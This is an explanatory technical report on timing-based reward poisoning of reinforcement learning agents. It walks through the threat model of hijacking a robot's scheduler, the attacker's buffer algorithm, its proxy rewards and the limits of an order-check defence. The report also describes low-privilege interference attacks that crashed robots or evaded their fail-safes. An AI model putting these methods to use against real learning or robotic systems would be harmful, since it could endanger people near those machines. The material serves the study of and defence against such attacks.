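# Keeping rewards in order as a defence against reward manipulation in reinforcement learning, and where it fails

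## How an agent learns from rewards, and why timing matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and recommendation systems. Because rewards are the agent's main evidence of what its designers want, anyone who can tamper with them can change what the agent learns. Security researchers call this reward poisoning.

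Most work on reward poisoning studies attackers who change the values of rewards, but a smaller body of work studies attackers who change only when rewards arrive. A simple defence against these timing attacks is for the learner to reject rewards that arrive out of their original order. Whether this is enough depends on how the learner uses each reward.

### States, actions and returns

The Atari game Pong is a convenient example because the main experiments on timing attacks also used it. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the agent controls one of them. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, which in practice is a short stack of recent screen images, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. It then picks an action $a_t$ (up, down or stay) and receives a reward $r_t$. *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (2018) lists the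 rewards as +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when the opponent does, and 0 on the thousands of frames in between. A game ends when either side reaches 21 points, so the total reward lies between −21 and 21.

For comparison with later results, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reported average scores of −20.4 for a player that presses buttons at random, −3 for an expert human and 20 for its own trained agent. An agent that scores close to −21 after training has therefore learned nothing useful.

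One step of experience, $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, is a transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy, written $\pi$. A whole game is an episode. The agent's aim is a policy with a high return, which is the total reward it collects over the episode. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, and use the discounted return from step $t$ onward:

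$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and $t = 0$, $G_t$ is the final Pong score.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters because rewards in Pong come late. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports an average wait of about 60 steps from the start of a point to its reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 60 steps away counts for about 0.55 of its full value, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for only about 0.002, so the agent almost ignores it.

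This kind of delay is part of the game, and learning algorithms are designed to handle it. The winning stroke comes well before the ball passes the opponent, but the +1 always falls on the transition in which the ball gets past. A timing attack creates a different kind of delay, in which the learner receives the +1 for one transition while it is recording another. In this report, "pairing" means the assignment of each reward to the transition it is used to update.

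### The one-step update

Q-learning is one of the standard ways to learn a policy. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. After each transition it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The expression in the large brackets is the target, which adds the reward just received to the agent's own current estimate of the rewards that will follow. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

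Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and every entry in the table starts at zero. The agent wins a point at step 60, so $Q(s_{60},a_{60})$ rises from 0 to 0.1. When the same situation comes up again, the step before it still has a reward of 0, but its target is now $0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.099$, so its estimate rises to 0.0099. Over many games, the value of the point spreads back one step at a time until it reaches the stroke that won it.

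That chain depends on $r_t$ being paired with the right $s_t$ and $a_t$. Suppose the +1 arrived at step 63 instead, when the next rally had already begun. The update would then raise the value of whatever the paddle was doing at step 63. Because the formula has no check for this error, later updates would spread it to earlier steps just as they would spread a correct value.

A table with one entry for every possible Pong screen would be hopelessly large. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues introduced, replaces the table with a neural network whose parameters are $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the squared gap between the network's estimate and the same target as before:

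$$L(\theta) = \left(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s_t,a_t;\theta)\right)^2$$

Here $\theta^{-}$ is an earlier copy of the parameters, which the algorithm holds fixed while it computes the target. On the last transition of an episode there is no future reward to estimate, so the target is just $r_t$.

DQN uses experience replay, which *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) traces to Lin's 1992 work. The agent saves its transitions in a large memory and trains on random samples from it. Random sampling breaks up runs of neighbouring game frames, which are very similar and would otherwise make training unstable. The memory also lets the agent use each transition more than once. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 transitions for every update. If the algorithm makes one update per step, as in their published listing, it draws each transition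 about 32 times on average before newer ones replace it.

A DQN learner deliberately shuffles its saved transitions, so it can process them in any order, but each one must be internally correct. When the agent saves $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, it treats the current reward as the reward for the action it has just taken. If that pairing is wrong, the error is stored in memory and reused in repeated updates.

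Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this an assumption of synchrony and note that most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on it implicitly. The assumption is harmless in an Atari emulator, where the game can wait for the agent, but physical systems keep moving. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, lists ordinary causes of delay, such as the time a sensor needs to take a reading and the time a large network needs to choose an action. Liotet's thesis mostly concerns late observations and actions, but a reward that software computes from camera images can be late for the same reasons, even without an attacker.

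### Learning from the whole episode

Other algorithms do without the one-step target. REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992, adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays a complete episode with a policy $\pi_\theta$ that gives each action a probability, and then moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that would make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. (Some textbooks include an extra factor $\gamma^t$.) As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, the update tends to make an action more probable if a high return followed it and less probable if a low one did. A simpler version multiplies every term by the return of the whole episode.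 The two agree on average, because rewards earned before step $t$ contribute nothing in expectation to the term for $a_t$.

In practice, REINFORCE differs from Q-learning in how many rewards it uses to update each action. Q-learning's one-step update uses only the action's own reward and relies on the agent's estimates for the rest. REINFORCE uses every reward from that step to the end of the game, which should make it less sensitive to a reward that is shifted by a few steps. However, this also makes its updates noisier. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the return of a single episode as an unbiased but high-variance estimate of an action's value, which means it is correct on average but may be far off in any one game. In Pong, a good stroke can easily get a negative weight if the agent goes on to lose the game 21–5.

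### Changing the numbers

An attacker who can write to the reward channel replaces the true reward with $r'_t = r_t + p_t$, where the attacker chooses the perturbation $p_t$. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) worked out how large $p_t$ must be to do harm in tabular Q-learning. Their attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular policy and knows both the environment and the agent's current estimates.

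They proved that the agent still learns the correct policy if every perturbation is smaller than a certain threshold. This threshold is $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the smallest gap, across all states, between the true values of the best and second-best actions. They also gave a larger threshold above which the attacker can always succeed eventually. In their running example, the agent walks along a row of five cells towards a goal worth 1, losing 0.1 per move, and the attacker wants it to walk into the wall whenever it is in the left-most cell. The thresholds here were 0.0069 and 0.132. The theory doesn't settle whether attacks between these thresholds succeed, but one with a limit of 0.1 worked in their tests.

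A non-adaptive attack chooses each perturbation from the current transition alone, while an adaptive attack also takes into account what the agent has learned so far. Zhang and colleagues' main result is that an adaptive attack can install the target policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, where non-adaptive attacks can need exponentially many. This result requires large perturbations and a small number of states in which the attacker cares what the agent does. Experiments on rows of 3 to 12 cells agreed with the theory when the limit on each perturbation was 2, but with a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

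Deep reinforcement learning agents are also vulnerable. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked DQN and several other algorithms without knowing which algorithm the agent used or how its environment worked. They left the agent with a poor policy by corrupting the rewards on only a small fraction of training steps.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines when such poisoning is possible on a limited total budget in linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the arrangement of states, actions, rewards and transitions described above, and "linear" means that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a fixed list of features of each state and action. The paper's test is an optimisation problem, which searches for a false reward function,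 within a size limit, that leaves the rewards for the attacker's preferred actions unchanged but makes those actions better than every alternative by some positive margin in every state the target policy visits.

If such a function exists, the attacker has to change rewards only when the agent strays from the target policy. A competent learner strays less and less often, so the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If no such function exists, the attacker has to keep changing rewards at a steady rate for as long as training runs, even against an algorithm with no defences. The simplest example is a state in which two actions have identical features, because no linear reward can rank one above the other.

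Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three control tasks, using linear approximations that a neural network had learned. Depending on the task and the measure of success, attacks worked on 97 to 100 per cent of the approximations the test had marked as vulnerable, and failed on 88 to 95 per cent of those it had marked as robust. The researchers do not guarantee that the test's results also hold for the original, non-linear task.

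### Changing only the timing

An attacker who controls only when rewards arrive has far less freedom than one who can change their values. The environment produced every reward the learner receives, and during a long rally in Pong the attacker may have only zeros to deliver. But a mistimed reward affects the learner's update just as a changed one does. Moving a +1 from step 60 to step 63 has the same effect as subtracting 1 at step 60 and adding 1 at step 63.

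These changes are large by the standard of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in Pong were 42 points, the whole range of scores, which is a very generous assumption. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their guarantee would still cover only perturbations below 0.21, so it offers a Pong player no protection against mistimed rewards. This does not prove that a timing attack would work, because the results on successful poisoning assume an attacker who can choose any perturbation within the limit.

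Checking that a reward's value is genuine does not help either, because every value in a timing attack is genuine. But if each reward carries a trustworthy time stamp, the learner can reject any reward older than one it has already received. This rule is the order check, which Sarkar and colleagues regard as a minimal level of security that is easy to add. It prevents shuffling, which seems to be most of what an attacker who cannot change the values could do. That leaves open whether training is safe when rewards cannot be altered and must arrive in order.

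## An attacker who controls only when rewards arrive

Sarkar and colleagues use the example of a car that learns to stay in its lane. Several programs estimate the car's position and heading relative to the lane markings from camera images, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Another program calculates the reward from those estimates. All these programs share an onboard computer, and a scheduler decides which runs next. If the scheduler delays the reward program, the reward arrives late and the learner pairs it with the wrong action.

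In the threat model, the attacker has taken over the scheduler and can delay any reward by up to δ time steps or drop it. The attacker can read the learner's memory but not write to it, so it cannot directly change a reward or the learner's parameters. Some of these powers are much easier to obtain than others.

### Taking over the scheduler

The paper's example of a vulnerable system is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a widely used software layer through which the parts of a robot exchange messages. Much of the work in a ROS 2 program happens in callbacks, functions that run in response to an event such as the arrival of a camera frame. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) explains that a component called the executor, which sits above the operating system's scheduler, chooses which callback runs next.

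Developers often replace executors for ordinary engineering reasons. *Impact of ROS 2 Node Composition in Robotic Systems* (2023) lists three executors that come with the standard C++ library and three more that other developers have proposed. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) obtains a family of scheduling policies from one existing executor with only minor changes to its code. An intruder who could already modify a robot's software would therefore have little trouble installing an executor that delays rewards. Sarkar and colleagues add that the change could go unnoticed for a long time if the executor did nothing overtly malicious.

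Gaining control over when rewards arrive is hard. *A Novel Side-Channel in Real-Time Schedulers* (2018) notes that privileged access to a scheduler typically takes significant effort or resources. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on digital clocks, describes an attack that puts a self-driving car's sensors out of step with each other. This attack also requires privileged access to the car's software.

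Two earlier attacks on physical control systems, both of which Sarkar and colleagues cite, worked without this access. *Butterfly Attack* (Mahfouzi, Aminifar and colleagues, 2019) presents the first. In one of its examples, the motor controller of an electric car shares a processor with a less important positioning program. The positioning program has priority and runs for 10 of every 15 milliseconds. The motor controller needs 5 milliseconds in every 30 and has to wait for the positioning program to finish, so its command always comes out after exactly 15 milliseconds.

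The attacker blocks three out of every four messages that trigger the positioning program. The motor controller now sometimes gets the processor immediately and finishes after 5 milliseconds, but at other times it still takes 15. Although it has more processor time than before, the motor becomes unstable. The condition that guarantees this motor's stability is

$$L + 1.13\,J \le 15.06$$

where $L$ is the shortest delay and $J$ is the difference between the longest and the shortest, both in milliseconds. Before the attack the left-hand side is 15. During the attack, $L$ is 5 and $J$ is 10, which gives 16.3. The controller could cope with a long delay as long as it was always the same.

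Mahfouzi and colleagues demonstrated this only in simulation. When Baruah, Ekberg and colleagues tried it on real machines for *Who's Afraid of Butterflies?* (2023), they mostly failed. On a small ground vehicle, the attack raised the average error in sideways acceleration by 6.3 per cent, but the vehicle stayed on course. On a drone, the software sent each control command before it ran the GPS program, so delaying that program did not significantly affect the commands. Their simulations suggested that a single disturbance is rarely enough and that an attacker has to sustain a very specific pattern of delays over many cycles.

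These results are less reassuring for a machine that is still learning. A control loop reads its sensors every few milliseconds, so a good command soon replaces a bad one, but a DQN learner keeps reusing a wrongly paired reward from its memory.

The second attack is Chronos, which Ao Li, Jinwen Wang and Ning Zhang published in 2021. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), it showed that a program with no special privileges can make drones and self-driving vehicles lose control without exploiting any software bug. Attacks of this kind slow down critical programs by competing with them for resources that the processor's cores share (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues, *Demo*, 2024).

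Li, Wang and colleagues extended the idea with TimeTrap, a tool described in *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*. Their attack program runs at a lower priority than everything else on the machine and cannot access any other program's memory. On a real robotic arm, it competed for the processor's cache just before certain tasks were due to start and delayed ROS timers by more than two seconds. The arm hit the table and dropped the drink can it was carrying.

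TimeTrap also shows why an attacker would want to limit the delay. The navigation software on a second robot stops the robot if its sensor data are out of date, so delaying everything as much as possible triggers this fail-safe. TimeTrap searches for delays that are long enough to do damage but too short to set off such checks. Sarkar and colleagues similarly cap the delay at δ to keep their attack from looking too obvious.

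For the same study, Li, Wang and colleagues examined 241 timing bugs in popular robotics software. In about 24 per cent of them, the software had no explicit timing constraint or assumed one without enforcing it. Many of these bugs arose because the data had no time stamps. ROS can attach them, but developers often fail to pass them on through a long chain of processing. A learner that pairs rewards with actions only by when the rewards arrive would have the same kind of flaw.

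An attacker with few privileges could therefore plausibly delay rewards by slowing down the reward program. Choosing at every step which of several past rewards the learner receives is much harder, and probably requires control of the scheduler.

### Reading memory without writing to it

The strongest attacks in the paper also need an up-to-date copy of the learner's Q-network. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the attacker could get one by breaking into the kernel, the core of the operating system, or by using a side channel, which means inferring secret data from traces such as a program's use of the cache.

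Side channels leak useful information, but usually much less than this. One of the papers they cite, Luo, Myers and Suh's *Stealthy Tracking of Autonomous Vehicles with Cache Side Channels*, uses the cache to infer a vehicle's route or location. *CacheOut* (2020) recovered weights from a small trained neural network. *DeepSteal* (2021) recovered the complete values of 55 to 63 per cent of the weights in a network with 11 million, over as many as 4,000 rounds of measurement. Those networks stayed the same during the attacks, but a Q-network changes with every update, so the attacker would need a new copy each time.

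Kernel access would solve this problem, but someone who controls the kernel can usually write to memory as well as read it, and so could change the rewards directly. Sarkar and colleagues point out that write access is often much harder to obtain because operating systems isolate programs from each other. This is a good reason to study an attacker who relies on side channels, but it doesn't explain why an attacker who already controls the kernel would bother with timing.

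Some processors offer secure enclaves, which are regions of memory that the operating system can neither read nor modify. A customer who rents a cloud server can train a model inside an enclave, which can leave the server's operating system with control only over when each thread of the program runs. *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is enough to corrupt training when several threads update the same model without waiting for each other. The attacker paused chosen threads and later let them apply out-of-date updates. The resulting image classifier assigned up to about 40 per cent of test images to a label of the attacker's choice, compared with about 10 per cent normally.

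An enclave would be a natural setting for a reward delay attack, because it gives the attacker a reason not to change the reward values. But it also hides the model's parameters. The operating system can find out which parts of memory a program accesses, but this reveals much less than a full copy of the Q-network. Constant access to that network is the least plausible power in the threat model.

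### The buffer, step by step

Sarkar and colleagues describe the held-back rewards as sitting in a buffer $\mathcal{D}_t$, which they call a "disk". In the unconstrained reward delay attack, in which the learner has no order check, each time step goes as follows:

1. The learner takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$.
2. The attacker puts $r_t$ into the buffer.
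3. The attacker chooses one reward from the buffer, $r_t^{\alpha}$, and publishes it, which means letting it through to the learner.
4. The learner saves the transition $(s_t, a_t, r_t^{\alpha}, s_{t+1})$, as if $r_t^{\alpha}$ were the reward for $a_t$.
5. The attacker removes the published reward from the buffer and drops any reward that has been there for more than δ steps.
6. The learner draws a batch of saved transitions and updates its Q-network in the usual way.

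Suppose that δ is 3, that the agent wins a point in Pong at step 60, and that the buffer already holds the zeros from steps 58 and 59. The attacker might then proceed like this:

| Step | Reward that arrives | Steps whose rewards are in the buffer | Reward the attacker publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +1 | 58, 59, 60 | 0, from step 58 |
| 61 | 0 | 59, 60, 61 | 0, from step 61 |
| 62 | 0 | 59, 60, 62 | 0, from step 59 |
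| 63 | 0 | 60, 62, 63 | +1, from step 60 |

The learner records no reward for its action at step 60 and a reward of +1 for its action at step 63. If the attacker had published another zero at step 63, the +1 for winning the point would have expired at the next step, and the learner would never have received it.

In most of the experiments δ was 8. A point in Pong takes about 60 steps on average, so the buffer usually contains only zeros, and then it makes no difference which one the attacker publishes. The choice matters only in the few steps after a point, when the attacker decides which action, if any, gets the credit or blame.

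In practice, the attacker needs a stock of rewards in the buffer before it can delay any. If the buffer starts empty and the attacker publishes one reward for each that arrives, the only reward available is always the newest, so no delay ever occurs. Each dropped reward also reduces the stock by one. The attacker must therefore publish nothing on some steps. The paper allows this, but for the unconstrained attack it does not specify what the learner records on those steps.

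The other difficulty is that the stronger attacks require the attacker to choose rewards by their values. An attacker who delays the *calculation* of a reward doesn't yet know its value, and the delayed calculation gives the original answer only if the old camera image is still available. The attacker would do better to let the reward program finish on time and then hold back the message carrying the result. An executor could do this in principle, because it also decides when to run the callback that receives a message.

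### The two goals

Let $\mathbf{r}^{\alpha} = (r_0^{\alpha}, \dots, r_{T-1}^{\alpha})$ be the full sequence of rewards that the attacker publishes over $T$ updates. An untargeted attack tries to make the trained agent as bad as possible:

$$\min_{\mathbf{r}^{\alpha}} \; Q_T\big(s, \tilde{\pi}(s)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{\pi}(s)$ is the action the agent takes in state $s$ after training on the published rewards, and $Q_T$ is the Q-function it would have learned without the attack. The attacker therefore minimises the value that $Q_T$ assigns to the poisoned agent's chosen action. The formula covers only one state, but a low score in the game requires bad choices in many of the states the agent meets. In the experiments, Sarkar and colleagues measured success by the total reward in test episodes.

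A targeted attack tries to make the agent take particular actions. For each state, the attacker specifies a set of acceptable actions $f(s)$ and wants the poisoned Q-function $\tilde{Q}_T$ to satisfy

$$\arg\max_{a} \tilde{Q}_T(s,a) \in f(s)$$

in every state where $f(s)$ differs from what the agent would normally do. Since the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, this makes it choose one of the attacker's actions.

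The experiments used Pong and Breakout, another Atari game, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In both games, the target action was to stay still, and the target states were those in which a well-trained agent would have moved. The attacker didn't mind what the agent did in other states. Sarkar and colleagues identified the target states using a separate Q-network they had trained without any attack, so a real attacker would need to have solved the task already, or at least to have a fairly good idea of what a competent agent would do.

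### Why choosing rewards is a decision process

The attacker can't simply pick the most harmful reward at each step, because each choice affects later ones. If it gives the learner a +1 now, it can't use that +1 three steps later, when it might do more damage. Each published reward also changes the learner's Q-network, and therefore how the agent plays and which rewards enter the buffer.

Sarkar and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a Markov decision process of its own. Its state is

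$$o_t = (\sigma_t, \mathcal{D}_t), \qquad \sigma_t = \big(Q_t, (s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

which combines the learner's current Q-function and latest transition with the contents of the buffer, including how long each reward has been there. The attacker's action is the choice of a reward to publish. For this to be a true Markov decision process, the current state must contain everything needed to predict what happens next. As the paper notes, it does if the learner updates only on its latest transition. The learner in the experiments used experience replay, however, so its next Q-function also depended on which old transitions it happened to draw. For that learner, $o_t$ is only an approximation to the full state.

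The number of possible states is very large, so the attacker uses deep Q-learning too. The attacker's Q-network estimates how much each reward in the buffer would contribute to the attack if published now. The attacker usually publishes the reward with the highest estimate, but occasionally publishes a random one to explore. It saves these choices in a separate replay memory and trains on them. Both networks use Double DQN, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values.

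The attacker's network trains alongside the learner's from the first step, so its early choices should be little better than random. A more patient attacker could train the network beforehand on a practice copy of the learner.

### Stand-in rewards

The attacker's Q-network needs its own reward, but neither of the two goals can be used during training because both depend on the learner's final Q-function. The untargeted goal also requires $Q_T$, the result of a second training run without the attack. Even if the attacker had these Q-functions, it would get only a single score at the end of a very long sequence of choices, with little indication of which ones had helped. Sarkar and colleagues replace the true goals with proxy rewards that the attacker can calculate at every step.

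For the untargeted attack, the stand-in reward is

$$\tilde{R}_t = -\sum_{a} \tilde{\pi}_{t+1}(s_t,a)\,Q_t(s_t,a), \qquad \tilde{\pi}_{t+1}(s_t,a) = \frac{e^{\tilde{Q}_{t+1}(s_t,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\tilde{Q}_{t+1}(s_t,b)}}$$

$Q_t$ is the learner's Q-function before the update, and $\tilde{Q}_{t+1}$ is the attacker's prediction of it after the update. The attacker makes this prediction by updating a copy of $Q_t$ on the most recently published transitions, whereas the learner updates on a random batch from its memory. The second formula, the softmax, converts the predicted estimates into probabilities, so even small changes in the estimates affect the result. The attacker receives more reward when the update moves the learner away from the actions it rated highly before.

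For example, suppose the learner currently estimates the values of two actions as 1 and 0. If the published reward lowers the first estimate to 0.5, the probability of the first action becomes 0.62 and the attacker's reward is −0.62. If it instead raises that estimate to 1.2, the probability becomes 0.77 and the attacker receives a lower reward, −0.77.

According to Sarkar and colleagues, this makes successive Q-functions disagree, so that the learner's progress doesn't accumulate, and spoils any good estimate the learner happens to reach. Their explanation is plausible, but the real goal is defined by how the agent's actions score under an unpoisoned Q-function, while the stand-in uses the learner's own current one. Once the attack has made that function unreliable, moving the learner away from the action it rates highest might improve its play.

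The stand-in also rewards the attacker for making the learner underestimate its actions. If every estimate fell to −5, the attacker would receive +5, whichever action the learner preferred. But a learner that underestimates all its actions equally still ranks them correctly and plays just as well.

For the targeted attack, the stand-in reward compares the learner's policy before and after the predicted update:

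$$\tilde{R}_t = \operatorname{sign}\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(\pi_t(s_t), \hat{f}(s_t)\big) - \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(\tilde{\pi}_{t+1}(s_t), \hat{f}(s_t)\big)\Big\}$$

$\hat{f}(s_t)$ is a list with a 1 for every target action and a 0 for every other action, and $\pi_t$ is the softmax of $Q_t$. The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ measures how far a set of probabilities is from the target. With a single target action, it is minus the logarithm of that action's probability. If the target action is staying still and the update would raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.32, the cross-entropy would fall from 1.20 to 1.14 and the attacker would receive +1. If the probability fell, the attacker would receive −1, and the size of the change doesn't affect either reward.

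This is closer to the real goal than the untargeted stand-in is, because the target actions stay fixed throughout training. Its main weakness is that it is based only on the current state. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so an update that makes the agent more likely to stay still in one position may have the opposite effect in another.

### A simple rule for targeted attacks

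Sarkar and colleagues also tried a targeted attack that doesn't need a second Q-network. If $S'$ is the set of target states and $a^T$ the set of target actions, the attacker publishes

$$r_t^{\alpha} = \begin{cases} \text{the highest reward in } \mathcal{D}_t & \text{if } s_t \in S' \text{ and } \arg\max_a Q_t(s_t,a) \in a^T \\ \text{the lowest reward in } \mathcal{D}_t & \text{if } s_t \in S' \text{ and } \arg\max_a Q_t(s_t,a) \notin a^T \\ \text{a random reward from } \mathcal{D}_t & \text{if } s_t \notin S' \end{cases}$$

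The attacker trains the agent by ordinary reward and punishment, but can use only the rewards in the buffer. Just after the agent loses a point in Pong, the buffer contains a −1 and several zeros. The attacker can punish a movement with the −1, but the best reward it can give for staying still is a zero. After the agent wins a point, the attacker can reward staying still with the +1, but can punish a movement only by withholding it.

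The formula uses the action that the learner currently rates highest, but the paper describes the rule in terms of how the learner acts. The two differ when the learner explores by taking a random action, and the formula may then attach a high reward to an action the attacker doesn't want. Using the action the learner took would avoid this, and the attacker would no longer need to read the Q-network. For a lane-following car, watching which way the car steered might be enough.

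### Attacking without the learner's Q-network

The two attacks that train their own Q-network rely on the learner's current Q-function throughout, to choose rewards and to calculate the stand-in rewards. Research on supervised learning suggests a possible substitute. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who changes only the order in which a model receives its training examples. The attacker could not see the model, so they trained a smaller one on the same data to estimate which examples would be difficult for the real model.

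Shumailov and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from 91 per cent to between 26 and 31 per cent by reordering individual images. Direct access to the model gave no advantage in this attack. Access did help with the more precise task of installing a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger appears. The backdoor worked 91 per cent of the time with access and 68 per cent without.

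A reward delay attacker who could see the learner's states and actions might train a copy in the same way, but Sarkar and colleagues did not test this. The comparison is inexact because the reordered images kept their correct labels, whereas a reward delay attack separates rewards from the actions that earned them.

The paper's two baseline attacks don't require the attacker to know the learner's Q-function, the state of the game or even the values of the rewards. In the random attack, the attacker publishes a random reward from the buffer at every step. In the fixed-delay attack, every reward arrives δ steps late. When the only aim was a low return, both attacks ruined training about as thoroughly as the learned one. The fixed-delay attacker only has to delay one program by a constant amount, which takes much less control than the threat model allows.

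## What the order check forbids and what it lets through

A fixed delay leaves the rewards in their original order, so a learner that rejects only out-of-order rewards would accept all of them. The random attack would be less effective, because the learner would reject every reward older than the last one it had accepted. What else gets through depends on the exact rule and on how the learner matches rewards to actions.

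### The rule and its origins

Sarkar and colleagues assume that the learner puts a secure time stamp on incoming sensor data, and that each reward carries the time stamp of the data the software calculated it from. Publishing a reward makes every older one in the buffer unusable, so the attacker drops them.

The stamp has to go on the sensor data rather than on the finished reward. If the reward program stamped each reward after calculating it, a scheduler could run the calculations in the wrong order and the rewards would still have increasing stamps.

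Engineers have long used the same rule against accidental delays. In the control scheme of *Sequence-Based Control for Networked Control Systems Based on Virtual Control Inputs* (2012), commands travel over a network to an actuator, the part that moves the machine. The actuator stores a new packet of commands only if the packet has a later time stamp than the one already stored. *Handling Packet Dropouts and Random Delays for Unstable Delayed Processes in NCS* (2012) simulates a control loop with random delays of up to 0.05 seconds and a 5 per cent chance of losing a packet. The loop performed significantly better when a buffer discarded packets that arrived out of order. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) recommends the rule for agents whose observations and actions may arrive late.

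Developers can also get the rule ready-made. The ROS 2 documentation page *Message Filters* describes TimeSequencer, a filter that discards any message older than one it has already passed on. It is available in C++ but not yet in Python, the usual language for reinforcement learning. RTI's *DDS_DestinationOrderQosPolicy Struct Reference* documents a similar option, off by default, in a commercial messaging system. Dropping an old message this way doesn't update the status that reports lost or rejected messages, so an operator might not notice that anything was wrong.

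Most of these systems carry commands and measurements, where a newer item replaces an older one, as when a motor receives a new command. But a learner needs the rewards for both step 60 and step 61, and must match each one to its action. In ROS, a separate filter, TimeSynchronizer, matches messages by their time stamps, so a developer who installs only TimeSequencer gets messages in the right order but not matched to each other.

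TimeSequencer could even cause the problem without an attacker. It holds every message until its timestamp is a certain age, 0.1 seconds in ROS's own example, so that messages that arrive late can still be put in order. Suppose an agent takes a step every 20 milliseconds, receives its observations directly and gets its rewards through this filter. Each reward would reach the agent about five steps late, but still in order.

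### The rule in symbols

Let $\tau(t)$ be the step that produced the reward the learner uses at step $t$. The published reward is then

$$r_t^{\alpha} = r_{\tau(t)}$$

and without an attack $\tau(t) = t$. An attacker who faces no order check has to satisfy two conditions:

$$t - \delta \le \tau(t) \le t, \qquad \tau(t) \ne \tau(u) \ \text{ if } t \ne u$$

The upper limit exists because nobody can deliver a reward before the agent has earned it. The attacker sets the lower limit to avoid discovery, and the order check doesn't enforce it. The other condition prevents the attacker from using a reward twice.

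The order check adds a third condition. Over the steps at which the learner receives a reward, $\tau$ must be strictly increasing:

$$\tau(t) > \tau(u) \ \text{ if } t > u$$

In the earlier Pong example, the attacker moved a +1 from step 60 to step 63 by publishing the rewards from steps 58, 61, 59 and 60, in that order. A learner with an order check would accept the rewards from steps 58 and 61 and reject the other two, because both are older than the one from step 61. It would not credit the +1 to the wrong action, but it would lose the +1.

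The order check allows gaps. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the stricter assumption that the agent may use a late observation only after it has received and used all the earlier ones. In the paper's example, observation 3 arrives at time 4, before observation 2, so the agent sets it aside until observation 2 arrives at time 5, then uses both in order. Under the order check, the agent would have accepted observation 3 immediately and thrown observation 2 away.

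### Why the attacker has to pause

Suppose that the learner pairs each reward with the transition it is recording when the reward arrives. The reward's lag, the number of steps by which it is late, is

$$\ell(t) = t - \tau(t)$$

If the attacker publishes one reward at every step, the order check requires $\tau(t+1) \ge \tau(t) + 1$, and so

$$\ell(t+1) = t + 1 - \tau(t+1) \le t - \tau(t) = \ell(t)$$

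When the attacker publishes at a step, the lag can stay the same or fall, but it can't grow. The lag starts at zero because the buffer starts empty, so the attacker can create one only by pausing, which means letting a step go by without publishing anything.

Suppose that by step $t$ the attacker has paused $P$ times and dropped $D$ rewards. The environment has produced $t+1$ rewards, of which the learner has received $t+1-P$ and the attacker has dropped $D$. The other $P-D$ must still be in the buffer. Under the order check these are exactly the rewards newer than the last one published, and there are $t - \tau(t)$ of them, so

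$$\ell(t) = P - D$$

Each pause adds one step of lag, and each drop removes one. The fixed-delay attack is equivalent to eight pauses at the start and no drops, so the lag stays at eight for the rest of the game.

The formula also limits how well an attacker can hide. Since the lag always lies between 0 and δ, the number of pauses exceeds the number of drops by at most δ. Over a long game, an attacker who drops a quarter of the rewards must leave about a quarter of the steps without a reward, which a learner that counted those steps would detect.

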